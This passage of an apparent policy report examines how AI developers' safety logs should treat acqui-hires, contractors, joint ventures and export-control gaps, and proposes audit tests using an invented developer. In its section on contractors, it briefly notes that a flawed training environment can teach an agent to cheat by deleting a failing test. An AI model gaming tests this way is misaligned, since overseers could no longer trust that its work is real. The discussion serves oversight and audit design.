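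The CMA worked through the question in four steps.

1. It identified what Inflection had been doing before the deal. Most of the staff were developing "personal AI" for consumers, and a service for businesses was at an early stage.
2. It listed what had moved. Microsoft now had nearly all of the staff, their shared know-how and access to all of Inflection's intellectual property for developing models and chatbots. It had also gained access to computing clusters, although the CMA said its conclusion did not depend on them.
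3. It asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring people and buying technology separately, a test that comes from a 2015 Supreme Court case about the ferry operator SeaFrance. The CMA thought it had, because the team arrived with established projects and ways of working and could start immediately.
4. It asked whether that extra value came from the team and technology having worked together at Inflection. The CMA concluded that it did, because the team was continuing at least Inflection's consumer work inside Microsoft. The evidence included internal documents that the two companies had written shortly before and after the deal.

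The CMA did not think it mattered that everyone had signed a new contract. The waiver had to be in place before Microsoft made the offers, which also undermined its account of the hires as separate individual decisions.

Microsoft's best argument was probably that Inflection still owned everything it had built. The CMA replied that AI technology goes out of date quickly, so it keeps its value only if a capable team keeps developing it. Inflection had kept its models but lost most of the people who knew how to build new ones. The CMA thought hiring a team with the relevant know-how could count as acquiring an enterprise even without a licence.

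This was a first-stage decision, for which the CMA needed only to believe that there might have been a merger, so it carries less weight than a court ruling. The published version blacks out most of the evidence about what the team did next, so outsiders can follow the reasoning but can't check how closely the work at Microsoft resembled the work at Inflection.

The deal also had to be large enough for the CMA to review. Inflection was too small to meet the test based on UK turnover, so the CMA had to show that the deal increased Microsoft's share of some product or service in the UK, and that the combined share was at least 25%. Using visits to chatbot websites, the CMA put the combined share at 60–70%. Nearly all of that was ChatGPT, which the CMA counted as Microsoft's because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Copilot and Pi had no more than 5% each, so without ChatGPT the combined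 share would have been 10% at most, and the CMA would have needed a different measure to review the deal.

### Why the CMA cleared the deal

On 4 September 2024 the CMA cleared the deal because Inflection had not been a strong competitor. Its chatbot, Pi, ranked tenth of 14 by UK visits in February 2024, and Pi's share stayed roughly flat in the following months while many rivals grew. Inflection had promoted Pi's emotional intelligence, but competitors saw this as little threat and could copy it if customers wanted it. Microsoft's internal documents contained little evidence that it had watched Inflection closely. Potential business customers saw nothing in Inflection's models that more established suppliers could not offer.

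A competition regulator can reasonably lose interest in a company with few customers, but popularity matters much less for safety records. A failed test of an unpopular model may still be important to whoever trains the next version.

### Similar deals with Scale AI, Windsurf and Groq

Warren and colleagues list several later deals in which a large company hired a start-up's leaders without buying all of it. The start-ups include Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models, Windsurf, which made an AI coding assistant, and Groq, which designs chips for running models.

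| Deal | What moved | What stayed | Who kept the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024, about $650m | Almost all staff; a licence | The company and Pi, under new management | Inflection |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025, over $14bn | The chief executive and other leading staff; 49% of the company | The company and most of its staff | Scale AI |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025, $2.4bn | Two co-founders and research staff; a licence | The rest of the company, which Cognition AI bought the same month | Windsurf, then presumably Cognition |
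| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025, about $17bn | The founder, the president and other staff; a licence | The company and its cloud service, under a new chief executive | Groq |

The Groq deal shows how a deal's legal form and its accounting can differ. IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* (2025) reports that Groq announced the deal as a licence and said it would remain independent. TheEnergyMag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) cites Nvidia's annual report, which lists $13bn paid at closing and another $4bn due within a year. Nvidia recorded $14.4bn of goodwill, about 85% of the price, and $2.5bn of technology.

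Goodwill is the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the separate assets a buyer can identify. It includes the value of having a trained team already in place. US accounting rules allow a company to record goodwill only when it acquires a business, so Nvidia appears to have accounted for the deal as a business purchase. This shows that accountants can treat a deal as the purchase of a business even when its documents describe a licence, though it does not settle how competition law should treat the deal.

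Warren and colleagues report that the FTC investigated whether Microsoft and Inflection had tried to avoid merger review, and that the Justice Department was looking into a similar deal between Google and the chatbot company Character.AI. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman said the agency would examine these hiring deals. Warren and Blumenthal (2026) then wrote to Nvidia that its deal with Groq appeared to be structured to evade scrutiny. They put the price at $20bn, well above the amount in Nvidia's accounts.

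Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the Justice Department opened an inquiry shortly after Nvidia and Groq announced the deal, and has since sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Nvidia responded that the deal promoted innovation and rewarded entrepreneurs.

The senators quote a federal rule under which regulators must disregard any device a company uses "for the purpose of avoiding" its obligations and look at the substance of the transaction. Like SB 1047's rule on corporate structures, the federal rule requires evidence of purpose, which the CMA did not need for its decision on Inflection. Critics accuse these companies of avoiding merger review, but nobody has documented a company using a hiring deal to leave an unwelcome safety record behind.

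### Which earlier records a buyer should import

Suppose a start-up begins training a model in June 2023, and a test that November shows that the model gives useful help with cyberattacks. The following March, a larger company hires the team, licenses the model and continues training it. If the larger company's log begins on the day of the hiring, it won't include the November test. The engineers who ran the test may remember it, but an auditor would have to know to ask them.

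In acquisition accounting, a company that buys a business counts the business's profits only from the date it takes control, but it takes on all outstanding debts, however old. A known, unfixed weakness is rather like an outstanding debt, so the buyer's log should include it even if it was discovered before the deal.

How far back the buyer should go depends on what it does with the old work.

| What the buyer does | Earlier records it should import | Starting date |
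|---|---|---|
| Releases the old model or continues training it | All training, tests and approvals for that model | The start of the model's first training run |
| Uses the old methods or data in a new model | Tests that found problems with those methods or data | The earliest relevant test |
| Hires the people without any right to the old work | None, but it should log the gap and repeat the most important tests | The date of the hiring |

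Going back to the start-up's founding would be simpler, but it would fill the log with abandoned experiments that no longer affect anything.

The buyer should make a new entry in its own log on the day it receives the records, containing a fingerprint of the whole set, because inserting old entries at their original dates would require recomputing every later fingerprint. It should also ask the arriving engineers what is missing from the set and log their answers.

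A licence may not give the buyer access to all of a model's test results. Microsoft's licence covered Inflection's intellectual property as of the date of the agreement. The CMA redacted the list of what that included, so it is unclear whether test results were covered. If Inflection had found a new flaw in Inflection 2.5 two months later, the licence might not have entitled Microsoft to that result. A buyer that keeps using a licensed model needs a separate right to be told about later tests.

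The old company needs the records too, especially if it still sells the model and has lost the people who built it. The buyer should therefore copy them and leave the originals.

Windsurf's research staff went to Google, and the rest of the company went to Cognition, which probably received most of the files. An auditor asking about a Windsurf test from early 2025 might have to get the report from Cognition and find its author at Google.

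Outside suppliers' records may fill some gaps. Inflection built its main computing cluster with Nvidia and CoreWeave, a cloud company. CoreWeave's usage records, if it kept any, could still be available after most of Inflection's staff had left.

### Contractors that supply data, tests and models

A contractor can greatly affect a model even if its staff, files and computers are separate from the developer's. A data contractor's workers might write answers for a model to imitate, or grade the answers it gives. If their instructions are to reward a confident tone, the model may learn to sound sure when it is wrong. The developer should therefore record in its log what data it received, who prepared it and what instructions they followed.

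The developer should collect this information when the data arrives, because its relationship with the contractor may change. Google was Scale AI's largest customer when Meta bought 49% of the company. Warren and colleagues cite reports that Google and many other customers then cut ties because they regarded Scale AI as effectively part of a competitor. Scale AI also laid off 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors. If Google later needed to know how workers had prepared a batch of its training data, it might have to ask a company that Meta partly owned, and those workers might have left.

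Other contractors build training environments, which are simulated tasks where an AI agent practises and receives a score. A scoring error can teach the agent to cheat, for example by deleting a failing software test instead of fixing the program. The log should record which version of the environment the developer used and any faults that either company found in it, but the contractor can keep the code.

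A developer that logs outside evaluators' tests only when the results arrive can leave out the results it dislikes. It needs to log each test when commissioning it, so that an auditor can ask about any test that has no result. Clinical trial registers help researchers find unpublished studies in the same way.

Regulators can also check a developer's account of a test against the evaluator's records, if they can obtain them. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported that the FTC was expected to demand information from both developers and from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models.

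A client may also commission a whole model from a contractor. Inflection had planned an "AI studio" that would fine-tune its models for business customers. The studio was at an early stage when the team left, and the CMA's published decision names no customer for it.

Suppose a bank had ordered a model from Inflection to answer customers' questions. The bank would have described what it wanted and provided examples, and Inflection would have trained and tested the model on its own or rented computers. Inflection should keep the full record in its log because it would have directed the technical work. The bank should keep its instructions and the test reports, but requiring every client like the bank to run an AI safety log would be excessive.

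If the client is a frontier developer, it should log the training and tests too, because it will probably set the targets, decide whether the model is good enough and build on the result. The EU's rules already come close to requiring this by covering work that others do on a provider's behalf, but the US state laws are less clear.

One documented arrangement in the Inflection deal reversed the usual roles. Under the transition agreement, engineers who now worked for Microsoft helped Inflection's new staff keep its systems running. As with staff on exchange, any change they made to a model at Inflection's request belonged in Inflection's log. The published decision describes the work as ad hoc engineering and technical support, but does not give the number of engineers, how long the support lasted or whose computers they used.

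### Trade secrets, cost and small suppliers

Scale AI's loss of customers shows why contractors worry about confidentiality. A contractor that works for competing developers can't let one of them read the instructions or data it received from another, and it may also want to protect its own methods. A developer can keep records without seeing any of this material. It can log a short description of what it received and a fingerprint of the files, and an independent auditor can check the files themselves.

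Inherited records raise similar concerns, since the old company may not want a competitor to have its test results. But the parties to these deals already negotiate over legal risks. Microsoft paid for a licence and a waiver so that its new staff could use what they knew without being sued. A similar agreement could include copies of safety tests, or let an auditor read them if the old company refused to hand them over.

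The volume of logging is a more serious objection. If 500 workers each grade 200 answers a day, logging every grade would create 100,000 entries a day, almost none of them useful. Logging each delivery of data instead would take far fewer entries, and the contractor could keep the individual grades on file for a fixed period. Some errors would be harder to find, but an auditor could still examine a sample of the grades.

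It would be better for a developer to exclude routine work, such as translating a user manual, whatever it costs, than to exclude all small contracts. Excluding small contracts would save money, but a $20,000 test for dangerous capabilities can be more important than a $20m order for labelled data. Companies could also split a large contract to keep each part under the minimum.

Small suppliers could struggle to meet even modest requirements. A five-person evaluation company may have nobody to run a tamper-evident log, and strict rules could push developers towards a few large contractors. The developer can do most of the record-keeping, provided the evaluator keeps its final report and sends the report's cryptographic fingerprint to an auditor. If the developer later logged a more flattering version, its fingerprint would not match the one the auditor holds. The contract would also have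 to let the evaluator speak to the auditor without the developer's permission.

The duty to import records should also be proportionate when a developer hires people. Microsoft told the CMA that recruiting from other companies is an important part of a free labour market, and it would be unreasonable to investigate engineers' past work every time they changed jobs. The duty could apply only when a buyer takes on a substantial part of a team and continues its work, which is close to the CMA's own test. An engineer who moved alone would not trigger the duty, but might still know about a dangerous flaw in a model the new employer uses. Any employee should be able to report such a flaw, and the developer should log the report when it receives it.

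## Export controls: overseas subsidiaries and rented computing

US export controls on AI chips show how a rule can leave gaps when it applies to named companies and particular places. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the controls to limit China's access to the computing needed for advanced AI. For years, the controls left out many subsidiaries of restricted companies, as well as computing that Chinese companies rented abroad. BIS has tried to close both gaps, but it suspended its rule on subsidiaries after six weeks, and its rule on rented computing took effect only in November 2026.

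### What the controls left out

Since October 2022, exporters have generally needed a licence to send the most advanced AI chips to China. Separately, the Entity List names foreign companies and other bodies that BIS considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply a listed company with the goods specified in its entry, and for some companies BIS presumes that it will refuse the licence.

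Until 2025, a listing by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covered the company and any branch in the same country that was not legally distinct from it. It did not cover a separate subsidiary unless BIS listed that too, although an exporter still could not knowingly supply the listed company through the subsidiary. *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (BIS, 2025) explains that this standard was a problem because BIS kept publishing new rules to add subsidiaries, and a listed company could respond by creating more.

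The controls also missed rented computing, because they depended on who owned the chips rather than who used them. In 2009, BIS issued an opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS repeated that position in 2014. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in a Malaysian data centre even if shipping those chips to China would have required a licence. According to Grunewald's *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026), this was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China.

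### Chinese developers that rent chips abroad

*China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a lease that came to light through company filings. Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of TikTok's owner ByteDance, rented the chips in Norway from Nscale, a British company. Spring accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filing to sell shares in the US did not directly mention ByteDance, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

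Investors had to find out for themselves who owned Spring, although leaving out a customer's parent company is not evidence of concealment. An auditor would have the same difficulty identifying the owner if a safety log named the subsidiary in a contract but not its parent group.

Nscale's Chinese business may be much larger than this. AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Nscale's customers also include Tencent, which would use 6,000 Nvidia chips in Indonesia. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) reports that American and Chinese companies are investing billions of dollars in data centres in Malaysia.

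A lease does not show what the customer does with the chips, but at least some of this computing has been used for training. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in data centres in south-east Asia.

### Renting and suspected smuggling at Megaspeed

Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing. Unlike smuggling, renting was generally legal, but outsiders can find it hard to tell which a company is doing.

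Megaspeed, a Singapore company, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. It rented chips in south-east Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. An accountant deciding whether Alibaba should consolidate Megaspeed would have to consider this loan, but a rule based on shareholdings would not cover it. Secured loans are ordinary business, and this one does not prove that Alibaba controlled Megaspeed.

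Separately, US officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips were smuggled into China, though nobody has proved it. In a late 2025 audit, Nvidia found about 86,000 of the chips but could not find the other 50,000. It later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed has categorically denied smuggling, and PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025 as company conducts internal probe* (2026) reports that outside lawyers are leading the company's investigation.

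The Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed that they began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to Greenwood and Cameron's *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (2026). Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges as of 1 December 2026. A perfect count of the chips would establish where they were but not who had used them.

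In another case, Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rented banned Nvidia servers inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, the rental would not explain how the servers got into China.

### The affiliates rule

BIS tried to close the subsidiary gap with its "affiliates rule", which took effect on 29 September 2025. Under this rule, a foreign company faces the same restrictions as its listed owners if they hold at least 50% of it, directly or indirectly, alone or together. The rule considers only ownership, whereas California and New York define an affiliate by control.

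The rule adds listed owners' stakes together even if the owners are unrelated. In BIS's example, listed company A owns 35% of company C and listed company B owns 15%. Their stakes add up to 50%, so the restrictions apply to C. If C owns half of company D, the restrictions also apply to D, although A and B's combined economic interest in D is only 50% × 50% = 25%.

Now take two companies, P and Q, that want to buy restricted goods.

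| | Company P | Company Q |
|---|---|---|
| Listed owners | Two, with 30% and 25% | One, with 49% |
| Total listed ownership | 55% | 49% |
| Who runs the company | An unlisted owner with 45% | The listed owner |
| Does the rule cover it? | Yes | No |

The restrictions apply to P, which neither of its listed owners runs, but not to Q, where a listed company makes all the decisions. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* cites BIS guidance confirming that the rule does not cover companies that listed entities control with less than 50% ownership.

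BIS treats a large minority stake held by a listed owner, or other signs of control such as shared directors, as a red flag that requires further checks by the exporter. An exporter also must not supply Q if it has reason to know that Q is a front for its listed owner. BIS could add Q to the Entity List by name, but it would again have to find such companies one at a time.

If Q's owner bought another 1% of the shares, the rule would cover Q even if the same people still ran it. The 3% test in accounting gave companies a similar target. BIS asked for comments on whether its threshold should be lower, and a 25% threshold would cover Q. But no ownership threshold would cover rented computing, because a customer need not own any of the data centre. An AI safety rule that counted only work at companies in which a developer held a certain stake would likewise miss work done by contractors and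 cloud providers.

BIS had good reasons to choose a 50% ownership threshold. The Treasury Department already applied it to financial sanctions, so many exporters were used to checking it. Exporters rarely see the contracts that determine who runs a customer, and BIS can penalise them even for an honest mistake. A developer, by contrast, should know what work it is directing, so it does not need to rely on ownership to decide what belongs in its safety log.

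BIS's treatment of missing information would be more useful for a safety log. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much, the exporter must resolve the question, get a licence or find an exemption before shipping. FIN 46R, by contrast, let companies leave out some older entities when they could not get enough information. A developer unsure whether it directed a partner's work could follow BIS's approach and log the work until it had an answer.

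The affiliates rule is not currently in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notice *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025, with automatic reinstatement a year later. Just before the rule was due to return, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connects the extension to trade relations with China. Neither BIS notice gives a fault in the rule as the reason, so the suspension is poor evidence about how well the rule worked.

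### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dealt with rented computing in a separate rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around the existing restrictions.

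The rule works through the supply of chips. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know that three things are true:

- The chips will go into a data centre that provides computing to or for other companies.
- Those companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
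- The computing provided to them exceeds a set threshold.

A licence may also be necessary if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived.

The deciding fact for a lease like Spring's is ByteDance's headquarters in China, regardless of Spring's address in Singapore or the chips' location in Norway. The words "to or for" also appear to cover an intermediary with no Chinese parent that rents computing on a Chinese company's behalf, so the rule would depend partly on who benefits from the computing.

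BIS set the threshold at 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's B200 can perform about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. About 333 of these chips would reach the threshold, and the 2,000 that Spring rented would score six times the threshold. At full speed, 333 chips would take about two years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule can cover customers much smaller than a frontier developer.

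BIS counts linked data centres together if they work as a single system. This partly addresses training runs spread across several sites, a case California's law leaves unclear when different companies run the sites. But the threshold is based on how much computing a customer can use, so a customer could exceed it without training anything.

The same rule also restricts exports by destination, requiring licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for many US-owned users. These restrictions may need updating if companies build data centres in other countries, whereas the condition about a customer's headquarters applies worldwide.

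Data centres that already served these customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January and could still change it. Morrison Foerster note that BIS makes contestable claims about whether earlier deals were legal, so companies that thought their leases were lawful may face a dispute about them.

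### Making cloud providers identify their customers

To follow the new rule reliably, a data centre operator has to find out who its customers' ultimate parent companies are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a more direct requirement, under which US cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. It had not finalised the proposal when the Biden administration ended a year later. The House of Representatives also passed a bill in 2024 that would have extended export controls to remote access, but the bill did not become law before that Congress ended.

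The proposed reports would have been more useful to a safety auditor than a customer's name, because they would have identified particular training runs. The provider would have held this information separately from the developer, as with the checks in California's vetoed SB 1047. But the proposal covered only foreign customers of US providers, so it would not have required reports on an American developer renting computers in the United States.

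### Denying access and recording work

Export controls are meant to stop certain companies from getting chips, so a company that falls within them may lose its computing. A developer that falls within a safety log's reporting boundary only has to record its work, which it may be fully entitled to do. Companies therefore have a much stronger reason to restructure to avoid export controls than to avoid a safety log.

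Chinese developers also had a different motive. They rented chips abroad because they could not freely buy them at home. No one has shown that they did so to keep training or tests out of safety records, and their use of foreign data centres is weak evidence of whether an American developer would hide work from its own records.

Drawing the boundary too widely also does more harm in export controls than in a safety log. If BIS does so, it can block legitimate trade and push customers towards other suppliers. Including a few doubtful joint ventures in a safety log takes some staff time and may raise confidentiality problems, but nobody has to stop working. The log's designers can therefore include more borderline cases than BIS can.

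Nationality matters for export controls, but it should not affect what a developer records in its safety log. If ByteDance kept a safety log, a model its staff trained in Norway would belong in it for the same reason as one they trained in Beijing.

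## Three boundary rules compared on one AI developer

Two developers could do identical work, keep equally careful logs and still report very different amounts of it, because they draw the reporting boundary differently. Take an invented developer, Larkmoor. Over one year, five organisations train models for Larkmoor or with its technology, using 6.0 × 10^26 computing operations in total:

- Larkmoor itself, the parent company, uses 3.0 × 10^26.
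- A subsidiary that Larkmoor wholly owns uses 0.8 × 10^26.
- A joint venture uses 1.2 × 10^26 on a single model. Larkmoor owns only 20% of the venture but directs its training.
- A contractor uses 0.4 × 10^26 to train a model that Larkmoor ordered.
- A cloud partner uses 0.6 × 10^26 to adapt one of Larkmoor's models for its own products, without direction from Larkmoor.

### What each rule leaves out

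A parent-only log covers only work by the parent company. A majority-ownership log also covers work by any company in which Larkmoor holds more than half the shares. A power-and-benefit log covers all work that Larkmoor directs and whose results it can use, whoever owns the organisation doing it.

| Who does the work | Operations (× 10^26) | Parent-only | Majority-ownership | Power-and-benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
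| Parent | 3.0 | Logged | Logged | Logged |
| Subsidiary | 0.8 | Omitted | Logged | Logged |
| Joint venture | 1.2 | Omitted | Omitted | Logged |
| Contractor | 0.4 | Omitted | Omitted | Logged |
| Cloud partner | 0.6 | Omitted | Omitted | Disclosed separately |
| Total logged | | 3.0 (50%) | 3.8 (63%) | 5.4 (90%) |

The majority-ownership log leaves out the venture's model, which is large enough to pass the 10^26 threshold in state law by itself. An auditor reading that log would not learn that the model existed. The log's coverage can also change even if the work stays the same. If Larkmoor sold 51% of its subsidiary but kept directing the training there, coverage would fall from 63% to 50%. If it instead bought another 31% of the venture, coverage would rise to 83%.

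Ownership is at least easy to check. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in rules for AI that companies use internally. Rules based on what a system does are well targeted, but they depend on companies' own reports, which regulators can't easily verify. Mechanical thresholds are easier to verify but may cover too much or too little.

The power-and-benefit log covers only 90% because the other 10% is work the cloud partner decided to do. The partner should log that work. Larkmoor still earns fees from the adapted model, so it should disclose the partner's work as a significant outside interest. The entry would record the handover, as OpenAI's log would for a model it gave Microsoft, and state Larkmoor's financial interest.

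Larkmoor may not know exactly how much computing the partner used. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes letting developers use reasonable estimates where precise figures are impractical, as accountants do when they value some assets. Developers would have to justify the estimates in an itemised report that an auditor could check.

A wider boundary leads to duplicate reporting. If the venture, the contractor and the cloud partner also keep logs, a regulator who added up all four logs would get 5.4 + 1.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 7.6, although only 6.0 took place. Shared reference numbers would prevent this, as in the Microsoft and OpenAI example. To save work, one company could write the full entry and the others could refer to it.

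### Five questions an auditor can answer

The test in FAS 167 is who has power over a whole entity, but a developer can apply the same idea to each piece of work when deciding what goes in its safety log. If the venture's other owners order a training run, Larkmoor doesn't have to log that run just because it directs the venture's other runs.

Power here means being able to decide whether a run takes place, what goes into it or when it stops. Benefit means being able to use the result, including by learning from it. If learning didn't count, Larkmoor could direct an experiment conducted at another company, read the report and claim no benefit because it never received the model.

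An auditor can break the rule down into five questions.

| Question | Evidence | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the run? | Contracts, work orders, approval messages | A contract may give the decision to a partner that simply follows instructions |
| Who paid for it? | Invoices, cloud bills, bank records | An investor may pay for work it has no say in |
| Who holds the weights? | Storage and access records | A cloud company may store weights it has no right to use |
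| Who supplied the staff? | Staff lists, login records, exchange agreements | Staff on loan may take orders from the other company |
| Who can use the result? | Licences, delivery records, access records | A company may hold a right that it never uses |

Whether a run belongs in the log depends on who chose it and who can use the result. The other three questions help an auditor check those two answers. A scoring system, such as logging any run for which three of the five answers favor it, would be simpler but would give companies a threshold to design around, as the 3% test did.

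The work order for the contractor's run shows that Larkmoor chose the task, and the invoice shows that it paid. Larkmoor received the weights and is the only company allowed to use them. The run clearly belongs in Larkmoor's log, even though all the staff worked for the contractor.

The cloud partner's run would be harder to classify if the facts were slightly different. Suppose the partner proposed and paid for the run, but Larkmoor had to approve the training data, supplied three of the 20 engineers, and could use the adapted model from the following year.

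Larkmoor now clearly benefits, so the decision depends on what its approval right means in practice. If it can only reject data that would break the law or the licence, the partner still directs the work. But if messages show that Larkmoor's engineers rewrote the data plan twice and stopped the run for a week to fix it, Larkmoor shared the direction. Both companies should then log the run, which would raise Larkmoor's coverage from 90% to 100%. Under the accounting rules, shared power can mean that nobody consolidates an entity, which would be a bad result for a safety log. Until the facts are clear, Larkmoor should log the run provisionally.

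This could discourage useful collaboration. Larkmoor's lawyers might tell its engineers to stop helping the partner, even with fixing safety problems. Kwon and Casper warn that a badly drawn boundary can burden legitimate research and deter useful experiments. The rule would do less damage if giving advice did not count as directing the work, and if an outside researcher's independent study of a model required only a log entry recording the access. Some deterrence would remain, because the entry could later become evidence in a lawsuit.

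Companies would also look for ways around the test, as banks did with expected loss notes. Larkmoor could suggest a training run and let a partner formally choose it, overpay for unrelated cloud services instead of paying for the training, or take an option to buy the weights later. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer could also openly release a half-trained model, then leave the early training out of its count because the model is now a free public resource. They suggest still counting anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before the new project began. Their definition of a developer can also include several legal entities in a formal partnership.

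Five kinds of evidence make avoidance harder, because Larkmoor would need contracts, payments, access records and staff records that all supported the same false account. It could legitimately keep a run out of its log by giving up the decisions about the run or the use of its results, but then the work would no longer be Larkmoor's in any important sense.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, are more relaxed about avoidance. They want the law to regulate large AI developers as companies instead of regulating particular models, for example once a company spends over $1bn a year on AI research and development. They accept that a developer might divide its spending among several entities to stay below the limit, but they note that courts and regulators have dealt with similar tactics before:

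- Courts can "pierce the veil" between a company and its owners and make the owners answer for the company's debts.
- Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies.
- Labour law can treat several closely integrated companies as one employer.
- Banking regulators can look for common control.

These methods work better for groups with common owners or managers than for an independent contractor that does what its customer asks. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. That seems optimistic, since Enron was a single, very large company and Chewco still stayed out of its accounts for four years.

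### What the audit proposals say about scope

Several proposals for auditing AI developers recommend looking beyond individual models, but they say much less about where a company ends.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the company as a whole. They warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor approves a developer's best-known system and misses a riskier one, such as an early version built for a partner or a set of weights moved to a customer's data centre. At their "moderate" level of assurance, an audit would cost perhaps $1m or more and still could not detect undisclosed training runs. At the "high" level, auditors would presume that all of the company's activities were in scope, and reliable computing records would help them find large undisclosed runs.

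Their definitions use "company" and "developer" interchangeably. Neither the definitions nor the sections on scope and access explain whether a venture like Larkmoor's, or its contractor, is part of the company. Auditors could therefore examine everything Larkmoor and its subsidiary did and still see only 63% of the training.

Two definitions of internal deployment, meaning a developer's own use of its models, similarly don't specify who belongs to the organisation. Kwon and Casper define it as use "exclusively within the developing organization", while Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as use "exclusively for the developing organization". The difference in wording is probably accidental, but if the contractor's staff used an unreleased Larkmoor model to complete Larkmoor's order, they would be using it for Larkmoor but arguably not within it.

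Stix and colleagues recommend that developers set up a board and a technical team to supervise internal deployment, and that they share safety information with selected government agencies. Before Larkmoor's board could supervise the venture's engineers, it would need to know whether they counted as internal users.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examine a different kind of auditor, one who works for the developer but reports to its board. Such an auditor could review models, the systems around them, and the company's governance, which are categories based on kinds of risk rather than legal entities. The auditor would plan audits around the company's main risks instead of reviewing each business unit in turn, so a risky joint venture could be a high priority. An internal auditor is supposed to have unrestricted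 access to the company's own information, but would still need a contractual right to see the contractor's.

The AI industry's guidance is narrower. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an association of leading developers, covers outside checks on models and safety claims and explicitly excludes broader auditing and legal compliance. Such a check could confirm that Larkmoor's main model refuses to help with biological weapons, but it would not reveal that the venture had trained another model.

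By contrast, the Atlantic Council, a think tank, has recommended that export controls on advanced AI treat subsidiaries, resellers and investors as a single unit. That would be too broad for a safety log, since a passive investor doesn't direct training. But the think tank also wants companies to disclose their ultimate owners throughout the chain of resellers and business customers, which would help an auditor identify the parties involved.

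Illinois has gone further than California and New York by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. It is the first US state to do so, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the requirement starts on 1 January 2028, and the auditor will check whether the developer has complied with the law's safety framework requirements. That is a different task from checking whether a development log is complete.

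Like the other two states' laws, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines affiliates by control and counts their revenue in deciding which developers are large. DLA Piper (2026) reports that auditors must get access to all necessary materials and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. But the developer must arrange the audit, so an auditor would probably need a contract to see the records of a venture the developer didn't control. DLA Piper adds that a draft federal bill would create licensed organisations to audit large developers, and that Virginia is studying a similar system.

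### When partners refuse access

An auditor can't request records from a contractor that nobody has mentioned. Kwon and Casper describe a similar problem for regulators, who may need information to show that the law covers a company but can't demand it until they have shown that.

An auditor could use Larkmoor's payments to find such contractors. Casper and colleagues note that a developer buying outside services may not know how much computing those services used, but the cost is clear and auditable. If Larkmoor's financial accounts show that it paid a contractor $30m for model training and its safety log contains no such run, the auditor can ask about the missing run. The method would miss unpaid exchanges, such as a partner training a model in return for access to another one.

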